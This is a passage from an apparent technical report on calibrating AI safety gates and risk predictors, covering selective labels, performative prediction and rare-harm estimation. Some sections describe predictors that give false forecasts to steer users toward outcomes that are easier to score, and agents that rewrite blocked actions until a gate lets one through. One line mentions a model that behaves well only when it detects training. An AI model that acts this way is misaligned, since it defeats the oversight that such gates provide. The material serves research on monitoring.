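Newer guard models are not clearly better. On seven benchmarks in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 12.7% for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 also did far worse on a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes (1.69 against 0.47, where lower is better). LLaDA-Guard, the model that the paper introduces, had the lowest average ECE, at 8.8%.

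A guard can do much better if its developers train it to predict a probability instead of a label. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used the first few tokens of a response to predict how likely the full response was to be unsafe. The researchers had the model finish each response 16 times, then trained ProbGuard to predict the share of the results that an automated judge classified as unsafe.

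One test compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods on responses from three models to prompts from three datasets. ProbGuard had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, with an average of 0.037. The best alternative averaged 0.131, and stated confidence averaged 0.196. A method that asks the model whether a claim is true and reads its token probabilities averaged 0.283.

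The comparison favors ProbGuard because the other methods were not trained to predict this target. The target is also an estimate of the judge's output. In a separate check on one dataset, the judge missed 5.6% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. ProbGuard was trained using the same judge, so it could reproduce the judge's errors and still appear perfectly calibrated.

### Consistency between related questions

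Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. If a model gives a 70% probability that a command is harmful and a 60% probability that it is not, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Li and colleagues used this kind of check to test Qwen and Jev, the commercial decision model described earlier. They chose 160 items about whether one sentence follows from another or what a medical abstract concludes. Each item had three possible answers, exactly one of which was correct.

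The probabilities a system gives for a label and for its negation should add up to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.122 for Qwen's stated probabilities and 0.293 for Qwen's token probabilities. Jev's answers vary slightly when the same question is repeated, but this variation accounts for only about a fifth of its error. Jev's average error was 0.018 for answers below 10% or above 90%, where most safety thresholds lie.

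Jev was less consistent with three labels. Exactly one label applies to each item, so the three probabilities should add up to 1. When Li and colleagues asked about each label separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Its average probability was therefore 0.38 instead of one third, which shows that its predictions were biased overall, whichever labels were right.

Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different types of question in one decision rule. A threshold tuned on answers to "is this harmful?" may not suit a question that asks the model to choose among several kinds of harm. The probabilities from a choice question always add up to 1, but they may be less accurate. *Typed Decision Models* describes a case in which asking separate yes-or-no questions, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, gave much better calibrated probabilities than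 asking for a single choice.

Probabilities can also be consistent without being informative. A model that gave every label a probability of one third and every negation two thirds would pass all of these tests.

### Recent frontier models

Forecasting real events is a useful test for frontier models because outcomes that occur after training can't be in the training data. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 yes-or-no questions about events after July 1, 2026, such as whether UK growth would exceed a given rate. The models could search only for material published before that date.

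GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, scoring 58.4 and 57.5 on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Their calibration differed more, with an ECE of 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance if its predictions were spread evenly over the ten bins, so GPT-6 Astra's result is little evidence of miscalibration.

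Access to search lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for seven of the eight models. On 54 questions that also had a prediction market, the best models matched the market's accuracy. But with or without search, the models' average squared error was higher than that of a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of all the questions.

Another forecasting study, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), found that all the models overestimated the risk that late-stage cancer trials would not be completed. Their average forecasts of completion ranged from 65.8% for Claude to 71.4% for GPT-5.5, while 75.4% of the trials were completed.

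A DeepSeek model gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its squared error was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from forecasting the average rate every time. Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts the log-odds, reduced the model's error to 0.148.

Calibration seems to be improving across model generations. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.141 for Opus 4.5 and 0.069 for Opus 4.6. It was 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Size or price may also matter, since the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

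None of these tests measures predictions of harm, and calibration on economic or medical questions may not carry over to an agent's commands.

### How training affects calibration

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This usually gives well-calibrated token probabilities, because the training penalizes the model more when it gave a lower probability to the token that came next. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated checks rate highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies that found this later training significantly worsens calibration.

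Training with rewards (reinforcement learning) is a likely cause of overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on a small Qwen model and concluded that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident, while training on example answers produces calibrated confidence and can restore it after reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found that models became more overconfident after reinforcement learning on mathematics answers that a program can check. All the models it tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3 before this training.

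If a model earns a reward only for correct answers, it loses nothing by being too confident. A developer can change this by having the model state its confidence *c* and subtracting a penalty of (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2$$

which is smallest when *c* = *q*. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, claiming 100% confidence brings an average penalty of 0.30, and claiming 70% brings 0.21.

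The choice of training reward affects how well calibrated a model's confidence is, at least for small models. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training three small models with different rewards. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence, while a reward based on squared error produced good calibration. The pattern was similar across the datasets.

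There is less evidence that calibration carries over to tasks outside the training data. ProbGuard, trained on responses from one model, had ECEs of 0.028 and 0.007 on responses from two other models, but the prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts. Jev is a harder test because customers write their own questions. Its developer trained it with Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, a method whose details are not public. Jev's ECE still ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 across the datasets in the earlier study of tested thresholds.

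Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) found in *TypedBench* that Jev was underconfident on most questions but overconfident when it had to identify the intent behind a potentially harmful prompt. They wrote programs that generate new test cases, such as support tickets and emails, and label them by stated rules, so Jev could not have seen the answers in training. Because the direction of Jev's error varies, they recommend correcting its probabilities separately for each question.

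Jev's probabilities also come in steps of 1%, and *Typed Decision Models* reports that none of 2.4 million answers was below 1%. If missing a harmful case is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the decision threshold is below 1%, so a gate that applied it to Jev's answers would block everything.

### Errors among allowed and blocked cases

Sharma and colleagues also tested software that used the probabilities to flag phishing emails automatically. They counted a missed attack as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the software flagged any email with a phishing probability above about 4.8%. Jev was underconfident and gave almost every legitimate email a probability above that threshold, so the software flagged 498 of 500 emails, although only about half were phishing.

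In another test, the models set the priority of support tickets, and each level too low cost twice as much as each level too high. The table shows the total cost per 10,000 tickets from using each model's most likely answer and from choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost.

| Model | Most likely answer | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 4,780 | 7,960 |
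| Kev, 4 billion parameters | 8,980 | 5,000 |

Relying on the most likely answer was a serious mistake in the case of the patient with chest discomfort, but here it worked better for the two most accurate models, because their answers were usually right and their probabilities were too cautious. The less accurate model did better using its probabilities.

These results reflect the decisions, but they don't show whether the predicted risk was accurate among the cases where the system chose each action. None of these studies reports the average predicted risk and the actual rate of harm separately for allowed and blocked cases. The study of tested thresholds measured the rate of harm among allowed cases, but it compared that rate with a budget rather than with the average predicted risk.

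Hu splits the ECE by whether items are truly harmful, which is a different comparison. Suppose a model gives 100 items a 30% risk of harm, flags none of them, and 30 are harmful. Its probabilities are right, and it is 70% confident in each answer. But all its answers are wrong for the harmful items and right for the harmless ones, so the ECE is 0.7 for the harmful group and 0.3 for the harmless group. A large ECE in one group may therefore reflect ordinary uncertainty instead of bias.

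Hu has published every model's decision and confidence for each item, so a developer could make the missing comparison without new experiments. They could correct for the base rate, sort the items by the action that a 5% threshold implies, and compare the average predicted risk with the rate of harm in each group.

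## When the decision changes or hides the outcome

In a live system, usually nobody can find out which blocked actions would have done harm, because those actions never ran. The gate example has so far assumed that somebody could.

Researchers call this problem *selective labels* because past decisions determine which cases get a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in courts and banks. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Lenders see repayment only from the applicants they approve, so testing a credit model on those applicants gives a misleading estimate of its accuracy for all applicants.

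Decision-conditioned unbiasedness has one condition for allowed actions and another for blocked ones. If people notice the harm, the developer can check the first condition from ordinary records, but those records can't be used to check the second. For example, the corrected gate blocks 4,000 actions and correctly predicts that 420 of them would do harm. If only 40 would have done harm, the records would be the same, even though blocking all 4,000 actions would lose 4,000 and allowing them would lose only 800.

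A gate that learns only from its own records can correct an underestimate of risk, because it allows the action and the harm shows up in the records. But when it blocks an action because it overestimated the risk, it gets no evidence of the mistake, so it will tend to stay too cautious.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how badly retraining on accepted cases can go. Every applicant would repay a loan, but the model can't predict a repayment chance above 50% for the larger group, which is 90% of people. It can go above 50% for the smaller group only by going below 50% for the larger one. Trained on all outcomes, the model predicts 50% for both groups. Trained only on accepted applicants, who all come from the smaller group, it lowers its prediction for the larger group as far as it can. A more flexible model would avoid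 this failure, but it would still have no evidence about the larger group.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are hidden from labels that never exist. Whether a prompt breaks a company's rules does not depend on whether a guard model blocks it, so a person can read blocked prompts later and label them. But a command causes damage only if it runs, so a blocked command leaves no damage to label.

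### Releasing blocked actions at random

The most direct remedy is to let a few blocked actions through at random. If the developer releases 1% of the corrected gate's 4,000 blocked actions, 40 actions run and about 4 do harm. The estimated harm rate is then about 10.5%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.105\times 0.895}{40}}\approx 0.048$$

or nearly 5 percentage points. This is weak evidence that blocking is right, because a true rate of 5%, equal to the threshold, would produce four or more harms about 14% of the time. Releasing 400 actions would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points.

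Each released action has an expected loss of 2.1, compared with 1 for blocking it, so 40 releases add 44 to the expected loss and 400 add 440. To use the new labels in a correction, the developer counts each one 100 times, since it stands for 100 blocked actions. The release rate can differ between groups as long as the developer knows it and adjusts the weights, but the risk of a group with no releases stays unknown. Releasing more of group B would add less expected loss than releasing more of group C, and would be more useful, because B's risk is closer to the threshold.

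Random release is unacceptable when a single harm is severe or irreversible, or falls on people who never agreed to the experiment. If a harmful action lost 20,000 instead of 20, the same 40 releases would have an expected loss of 84,000. Making releases rarer doesn't solve this because, as Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules*, people often can't commit to taking very bad actions at random, and tiny probabilities require enormous amounts of data.

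### Substitutes for the missing outcome

A developer can sometimes simulate the outcome of a blocked command by running it on a copy of the computer. This would show which files the command deletes. A simulation would show less about the outcome of an email to a customer, because the harm depends on people who are not in the simulation.

Other labels arrive late. A customer whose bank declines a payment may call to confirm the purchase, or may report the card stolen. But customers who call are not a random sample, and the bank may never learn whether the other declined payments were fraudulent.

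If several people make the decisions, lenient reviewers reveal outcomes that stricter reviewers would have hidden. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that uses these differences to evaluate models. The comparison is fair only if lenient and strict reviewers receive similar cases, and it provides no evidence about cases that everyone blocks.

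Shen and colleagues use expert judgment in a study of 2,497 patients admitted to hospital after a cardiac arrest. Nobody could observe whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors limited life support or another condition, such as organ failure, intervened. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. The older practice was to count all such patients as unable to recover. A model trained on those labels mostly learns to predict when doctors will limit life support. A developer who labelled every blocked action harmful would make the same mistake.

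Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for patients with missing outcomes, so testing only on known outcomes would not have revealed the disagreement. Bringing the researchers' own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on known outcomes. It is hard to say whether the lower accuracy was justified, because the experts' estimates are opinions that nobody can check.

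A developer who knows the hidden risks only roughly can still use a range. If between 5% and 20% of 4,000 blocked actions would have caused harm, blocking them prevented between 200 and 800 harms. Valdrighi and colleagues train a model on observed outcomes where they exist and on pessimistic values from such ranges where they don't. They prove a limit on how much the model can differ, after one round of this training, from one trained on every outcome. The limit is tighter when the ranges are narrower and fewer outcomes are missing, but it depends on someone supplying ranges that contain the true values. In a simulated lending problem, the method performed almost as well as training on every outcome.

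### Predictions that change what happens

So far the decision has only hidden the outcome, but a decision can also change it. If a patient is predicted to have a heart attack, doctors may give treatment that prevents it, which makes the prediction look wrong. Doctors may also withhold treatment because a patient is predicted to die, which makes the prediction come true. A prediction that influences the outcome it is about is called a *performative prediction*.

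Sometimes no prediction can be right. In one of Hudson's examples, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, the patient gets the care and the actual risk is 20%. If it predicts 20%, the patient doesn't get it and the risk is 90%. Retraining on the latest outcomes would make the model alternate between overestimating and underestimating the risk.

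Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to notice because the records seem to confirm them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive the treatment, and the hospital won't find out if the technology later improves enough to help them.

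A prediction can also hide evidence without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A patient who would have died anyway may die after doctors withdraw treatment. In the record, that death looks the same as the death of someone who could have recovered. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would stop a model from learning its own past decisions as facts, but it would leave little data on the patients for whom doctors most often withdraw treatment.

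### Accurate models that cause harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its measured performance improves. In the main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumors because they have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help most.

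Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast tumors. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumors and 40 with fast tumors survive. Without it, only 20 of those with fast tumors survive. The new policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not unusually large.

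Checking calibration would reveal a change here, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumors and only 20% survive. But calibration would also worsen if a model identified patients at high risk of a heart attack and treatment then protected them, so poor calibration after deployment can be a sign of either harm or success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for choosing treatment. In their setting, there are two groups of patients, and deploying the model replaces a policy of treating everyone or no one with a policy of treating only one group. If the same predictions match the outcomes before and after the change, the outcomes haven't changed, so the new policy made no difference. With more groups, a model could stay calibrated even if the new policy helped some patients and harmed others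 with the same prediction. Usefulness in the theorem also depends only on patients' outcomes, so the money a hospital might save by stopping a treatment that doesn't work isn't counted.

The recommended test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares how the two groups' patients do. This measures the effect of using the model, which no measure of accuracy can establish.

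### Good decisions when actions affect outcomes

The earlier proof that swapping actions brings no gain when predictions are unbiased assumed that the action doesn't change the outcome. If treatment does change the outcome, predictions that are correct on average for treated patients don't show how those patients would have done without it.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) solves this by predicting a separate probability for each action in each case. For the patients in intensive care, the two predictions would be a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Both are correct whatever the hospital does. The system then calculates each action's expected loss from that action's own prediction and chooses the action with the lowest.

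Their guarantee needs two conditions:

1. If the system follows its own rule, its average loss equals the average loss that the predictions imply.
2. The same holds for every competing rule on a chosen list, if the system follows that rule instead.

The system's rule then results in no more loss than any competing rule on the list, for the same reason that the hospitals in the earlier example could not gain by switching rules.

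Kim and Perdomo prove that one predictor can support good decisions for two different aims, which they call forecasting and steering. A school that is forecasting wants to predict accurately which students will graduate, while a school that is steering wants to choose the support that makes graduation most likely. They also prove that the predictor's complexity depends on the losses and rules involved, not on how complicated the world is.

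Their learning method uses data that is difficult to get, from cases in which somebody assigned the actions at random and then observed the outcomes. It also needs a model that can represent how an action's effect varies from case to case. Suppose treatment 1 works for 80% of one type of patient and 20% of another, treatment 2 does the reverse, and the types are equally common. A simple model that adds separate effects for patient type and treatment would predict 50% for every combination, so it couldn't help anyone choose a treatment.

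The gate is an easier case because blocking always prevents the harm, so the developer only has to predict what would happen if the gate allowed the action. Random assignment would still mean allowing some actions that look dangerous.

### What follows an action and what it causes

Without random assignment, a developer has to learn from past decisions, which people usually made for a reason. Suppose human reviewers allowed commands that delete files only after confirming that a backup existed, and the allowed commands did harm 1% of the time. That is the correct rate of harm for deletions that reviewers allow. But an automated gate that used the 1% would also allow deletions with no backup, which would do harm far more often.

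*Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) lists three assumptions that together make it possible to answer the causal question from past records. The decision in one case must not affect the outcome in another, every case must have had some chance of receiving the decision in question, and the records must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The developer needs all this information to train the automated predictor, but the predictor can run without some of it. In the deletion example, the records would have to show whether a backup existed.

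Coston applied this to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict whether a family would need services if the agency investigated. The predictions used only the family's history, but some methods also used the allegations in the call during training. Those methods had a lower estimated error than one that ignored the allegations. The comparison relies on the same three assumptions, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases they never opened.

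Forecasts about policy have the same problem. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, published by FutureSearch, a company that offers an AI forecaster, gives an example in which the model Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance of an AI disaster causing more than a billion dollars in damage. Its estimate was 62% if the United States passed a pause on training frontier AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. Opus 5 gave a pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that one would most likely follow a severe shock, which would also make a disaster more likely. The gap between the two estimates therefore doesn't show that a pause would be dangerous.

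The following invented numbers produce the same forecasts:

| | Chance of this situation | Chance that a pause passes | Disaster risk with a pause | Disaster risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| No shock | 98% | 0.1% | 5% | 7.5% |

A pause passes 1.5% of the time, almost always after a shock, so disaster follows 62% of pauses, compared with 8% of cases without a pause. Yet a pause makes disaster less likely whether or not there has been a shock. Weighted by how often shocks occur, the risk would be 6.2% if a pause always passed and 9.0% if it never did. A policymaker who compared 62% with 8% would wrongly conclude that pausing increases the risk.

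FutureSearch addresses this problem by restricting the kind of decision and changing the prompt. The decision must be hard to reverse and made soon by one specific person, who must supply the context. FutureSearch then prompts the forecaster to imagine advising that person and to consider each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react.

The second condition has some basis in theory. If the forecaster knows everything the decision maker knows, the choice reveals nothing more about the world, which is close to Coston's third assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a related result. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, then the correct forecast of what follows each action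 doesn't depend on which forecast is made.

Prompting a model for such a forecast doesn't ensure that it produces one. FutureSearch describes the approach as "not grounded in theory but in practice" and says it did not fix the pause example. That example fails at least the first condition because Congress is not one person. The forecaster's track record doesn't show whether its forecasts meet the conditions either, because only the chosen option produces an outcome. A better test would assign grants at random among borderline applicants, then compare the difference in outcomes between funded and unfunded projects with the difference the model forecast.

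### Predictors that steer their users

A predictor that makes a separate prediction for each action and is rewarded for accuracy can sometimes earn more reward by making a false prediction that changes the decision. Suppose a doctor chooses the treatment with the highest predicted chance of success. Treatment 1 succeeds 50% of the time and treatment 2 succeeds 25% of the time. If the predictor reports these probabilities, the doctor chooses treatment 1, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead reports 20% for treatment 1, the doctor chooses treatment 2, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The false prediction is never scored, because the doctor doesn't try treatment 1.

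The incentive arises because outcomes near 0% or 100% are easier to predict than those near 50%. In the intensive care example, a single prediction of 70% minimizes the expected squared error. Patients then don't get the extra care, so 90% of them die, and 70% is the closest the model can get to 90% without triggering care. Similarly, if developers scored a gate's predictor only on allowed actions, it might report a 6% risk for a hard-to-predict action with an actual risk of 4%.

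Ordinary training on past records doesn't reward such steering directly. Hudson lists ways it could arise anyway, for example if developers keep the models that score best in use, or if a model learns to choose predictions by their expected score.

Choosing actions at random removes the predictor's incentive to misreport if every action has some chance of being chosen and scores for rarely chosen actions get proportionally more weight. Boeken and colleagues credit this method to earlier work by Chen and others. With a 1% release rate, an error about a released action would get 100 times the weight, so the releases that reveal hidden outcomes could also discourage misreporting. Another option is to reward the predictor for how well things turn out for the user, but then somebody has to specify what the user wants.

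Hudson's method needs neither. Two or more predictors compete, and each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. For each action, the user considers only the most favorable prediction, then takes the action that looks best.

Suppose one predictor gives treatment 1 a 20% chance while the other gives the true chance, 50%. The doctor goes by the 50% and chooses treatment 1. The expected squared error is 0.34 for the first predictor and 0.25 for the second, so the first loses 0.09 and the second gains 0.09. If both give 20%, the doctor chooses treatment 2 and both score zero, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to the true chance. A predictor gains no advantage by steering the doctor towards a treatment whose outcome is easier to predict, because the prediction becomes easier for its competitor too.

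Hudson proves that the user then takes the best action in every equilibrium, where no predictor could do better by changing only its own predictions. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. Honesty about the actions the user doesn't take is optimal but not always necessary. If the predictors are honest but mistaken, competition doesn't correct the errors they share, and relying on the most favorable of several noisy predictions brings back the optimizer's curse.

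The experiments used small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained only for accuracy learned to steer the choice, and the user's results stopped improving early. Results kept improving under competitive training, which also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. Hudson notes that the method still needs testing in more complex environments and with predictors that have different information.

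### Agents that search for a gate's mistakes

The agent whose actions the gate screens can cause a similar problem. If the agent rewrites a blocked action until a version passes, the versions that pass will tend to be those whose risk the gate underestimates. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task will use whichever version passes. Training that rewards finished tasks would make this behavior more common.

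Suppose an agent proposes 6,000 actions with a 1% risk and 1,000 with a 20% risk. The gate always allows the 1% actions. It blocks the 20% actions 99% of the time, but 1% of the time it wrongly predicts a risk of 2% and allows them. Suppose also that rewriting a blocked action doesn't change its risk, and that each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of passing.

| Versions the agent may try | Risky actions allowed | Harm rate among all allowed actions |
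|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 30 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 634 | 2.8% |
| 500 | 993 | 3.7% |

The gate is the same in every row. With 100 versions, its average predicted risk for allowed actions is still only 1.1%, so predictions that were nearly unbiased for a single attempt are now badly biased. A test on held-out actions from an agent that didn't retry would not detect this bias. Kim and Perdomo's guarantee doesn't cover it either, because they assume that decisions affect outcomes but not which cases arrive.

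The online algorithm described earlier allows for an adversary that adapts to past predictions. If the agent finds a type of action whose risk the gate underestimates, the resulting harms push later predictions up. In the long run, the average predicted risk of the allowed actions must approach their actual rate of harm, so that rate can't stay above the threshold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that such methods also work when the predictions change the outcomes, however abruptly.

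The algorithm can respond only after harms occur, and an agent that keeps finding new weaknesses can cause many harms while the average error is still shrinking. The method also needs outcomes for blocked actions. If the developer drops this requirement, a gate that blocks every action satisfies the remaining conditions. Releasing some of these actions at random can supply the missing outcomes, but the estimates will be noisy.

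Correct predictions can also lead to bad results. In a version of Perdomo's example, harm is one percentage point more likely than predicted if the prediction is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if the prediction is higher. A predictor that chooses at random between 50% and a number just above it is right on average, and harm occurs half the time. Always predicting 0% would be wrong by one point, but harm would occur only 1% of the time.

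A developer can also limit how many versions the agent searches through. In the table, a limit of three keeps the harm rate close to that of a single attempt. The limit has to apply to the whole task, because otherwise the agent could start again with a slightly different request.

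## Harms too rare to check against records

Random releases, online corrections and held-out tests all depend on counting harms. Developers can't count a harm that has never happened and must not happen even once, such as an agent shutting down a power grid. They have only harmless cases to learn from, and they need a great many to show that a risk is small.

If every case carries the same risk *α*, the chance that *n* independent cases all turn out harmless is (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To certify with confidence 1 − *δ* that the risk is below *α*, a developer needs so many cases that a clean record would have a chance of at most *δ* if the risk were *α* or higher. Solving (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ *δ* for *n* gives

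$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

| Risk to rule out | Harmless cases needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| One in a million | about 2.3 million |

This is the binomial test from Learn Then Test, applied to a sample with no harmful cases. For a small risk limit, the required sample size is about 2.3 divided by the limit. One harmful case in the sample raises the required size for a 5% limit from 45 to 77.

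The number of cases needed also grows with the stakes. If allowing a harmful action were 20 million times as bad as blocking an action, the gate's decision threshold would be a risk of one in 20 million. Certifying that the allowed actions were below that threshold would take 46 million harmless cases. Collecting them in live use would be dangerous, because at a risk of one in 20 million, 46 million actions would cause an average of 2.3 disasters.

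Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check directly whether predictions of them are unbiased. Suppose a gate allows 100,000 actions with an average predicted risk of one in a million. If the prediction is right, there is about a 90% chance that none of the actions does harm. If the actual risk is ten times as high, the chance is still about 37%, so a record with no harm is weak evidence against even a tenfold underestimate.

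The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Millions of actions by copies of the same model could be safe until one change makes many of them dangerous at once, just as the mortgages all became riskier when house prices fell.

### Estimating rare outputs

Developers can try to estimate how often a model would produce a harmful output without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to do this on a problem they could also solve by brute force. They gave three small language models random text of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. To get reference answers, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000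 and one in a billion, and limited each method to the computation needed for 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two of the four methods used *importance sampling*, which makes a rare event more common in testing and then corrects the estimate to account for the change. Suppose one input in a million contains a trigger phrase, and half of those inputs produce a harmful output. A tester could put the phrase in one input in 100, which is 10,000 times its normal rate, and count each harmful output as 1/10,000 of an output. In 10,000 test inputs, about 100 would contain the phrase and 50 would produce harm. The estimate would be 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in two million, which matches the true rate.

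The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. The better one split the model's final internal state on each input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the token. The calculation is right only if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

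Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than this extrapolation. The fourth method, which fitted a bell curve to how far the token fell short of being the top choice, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the reference answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer who needs such an estimate won't have the reference answers. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten internal states passes the first level, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for six levels, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. No step requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. The method simulates internal states from a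 fitted distribution, so its estimates can still be wrong if the real states are distributed differently.

Importance sampling also fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. This matters for one danger they consider, a model that behaves well whenever it detects that it is in training.

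Their experiments covered only single tokens and artificial text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole responses. The method alters a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, samples responses from that version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original would produce harmful ones.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

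A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues call the probability that a request produces a given behavior its *elicitation probability*. They measured this probability for a small set of requests and used the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

The forecast relies on a regularity from the statistics of extreme values. If *p* is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* requests, −ln *p* tends to shrink as a power of *n*. Suppose the highest probability is one in 100 million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The tenfold increase in requests has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If this pattern continues, the highest probability will be one in 100 among 10,000 requests and one in 10 among 100,000.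 Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest values in the test set.

Researchers tested a method that forecasts the worst result in a large set of requests by fitting a curve to the highest results from a smaller one. They used automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test results, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

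Another test used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the instructions that set up the model for a particular job. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it acts.

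Small probabilities can also add up even when no single request is especially dangerous. If 500,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk using 1,000 test requests, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

All these forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption, and so does an agent that rewrites blocked actions until one passes. The forecasts also covered at most about a thousandfold increase in requests, while widely used models receive billions.

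### Guaranteed bounds for one prompt

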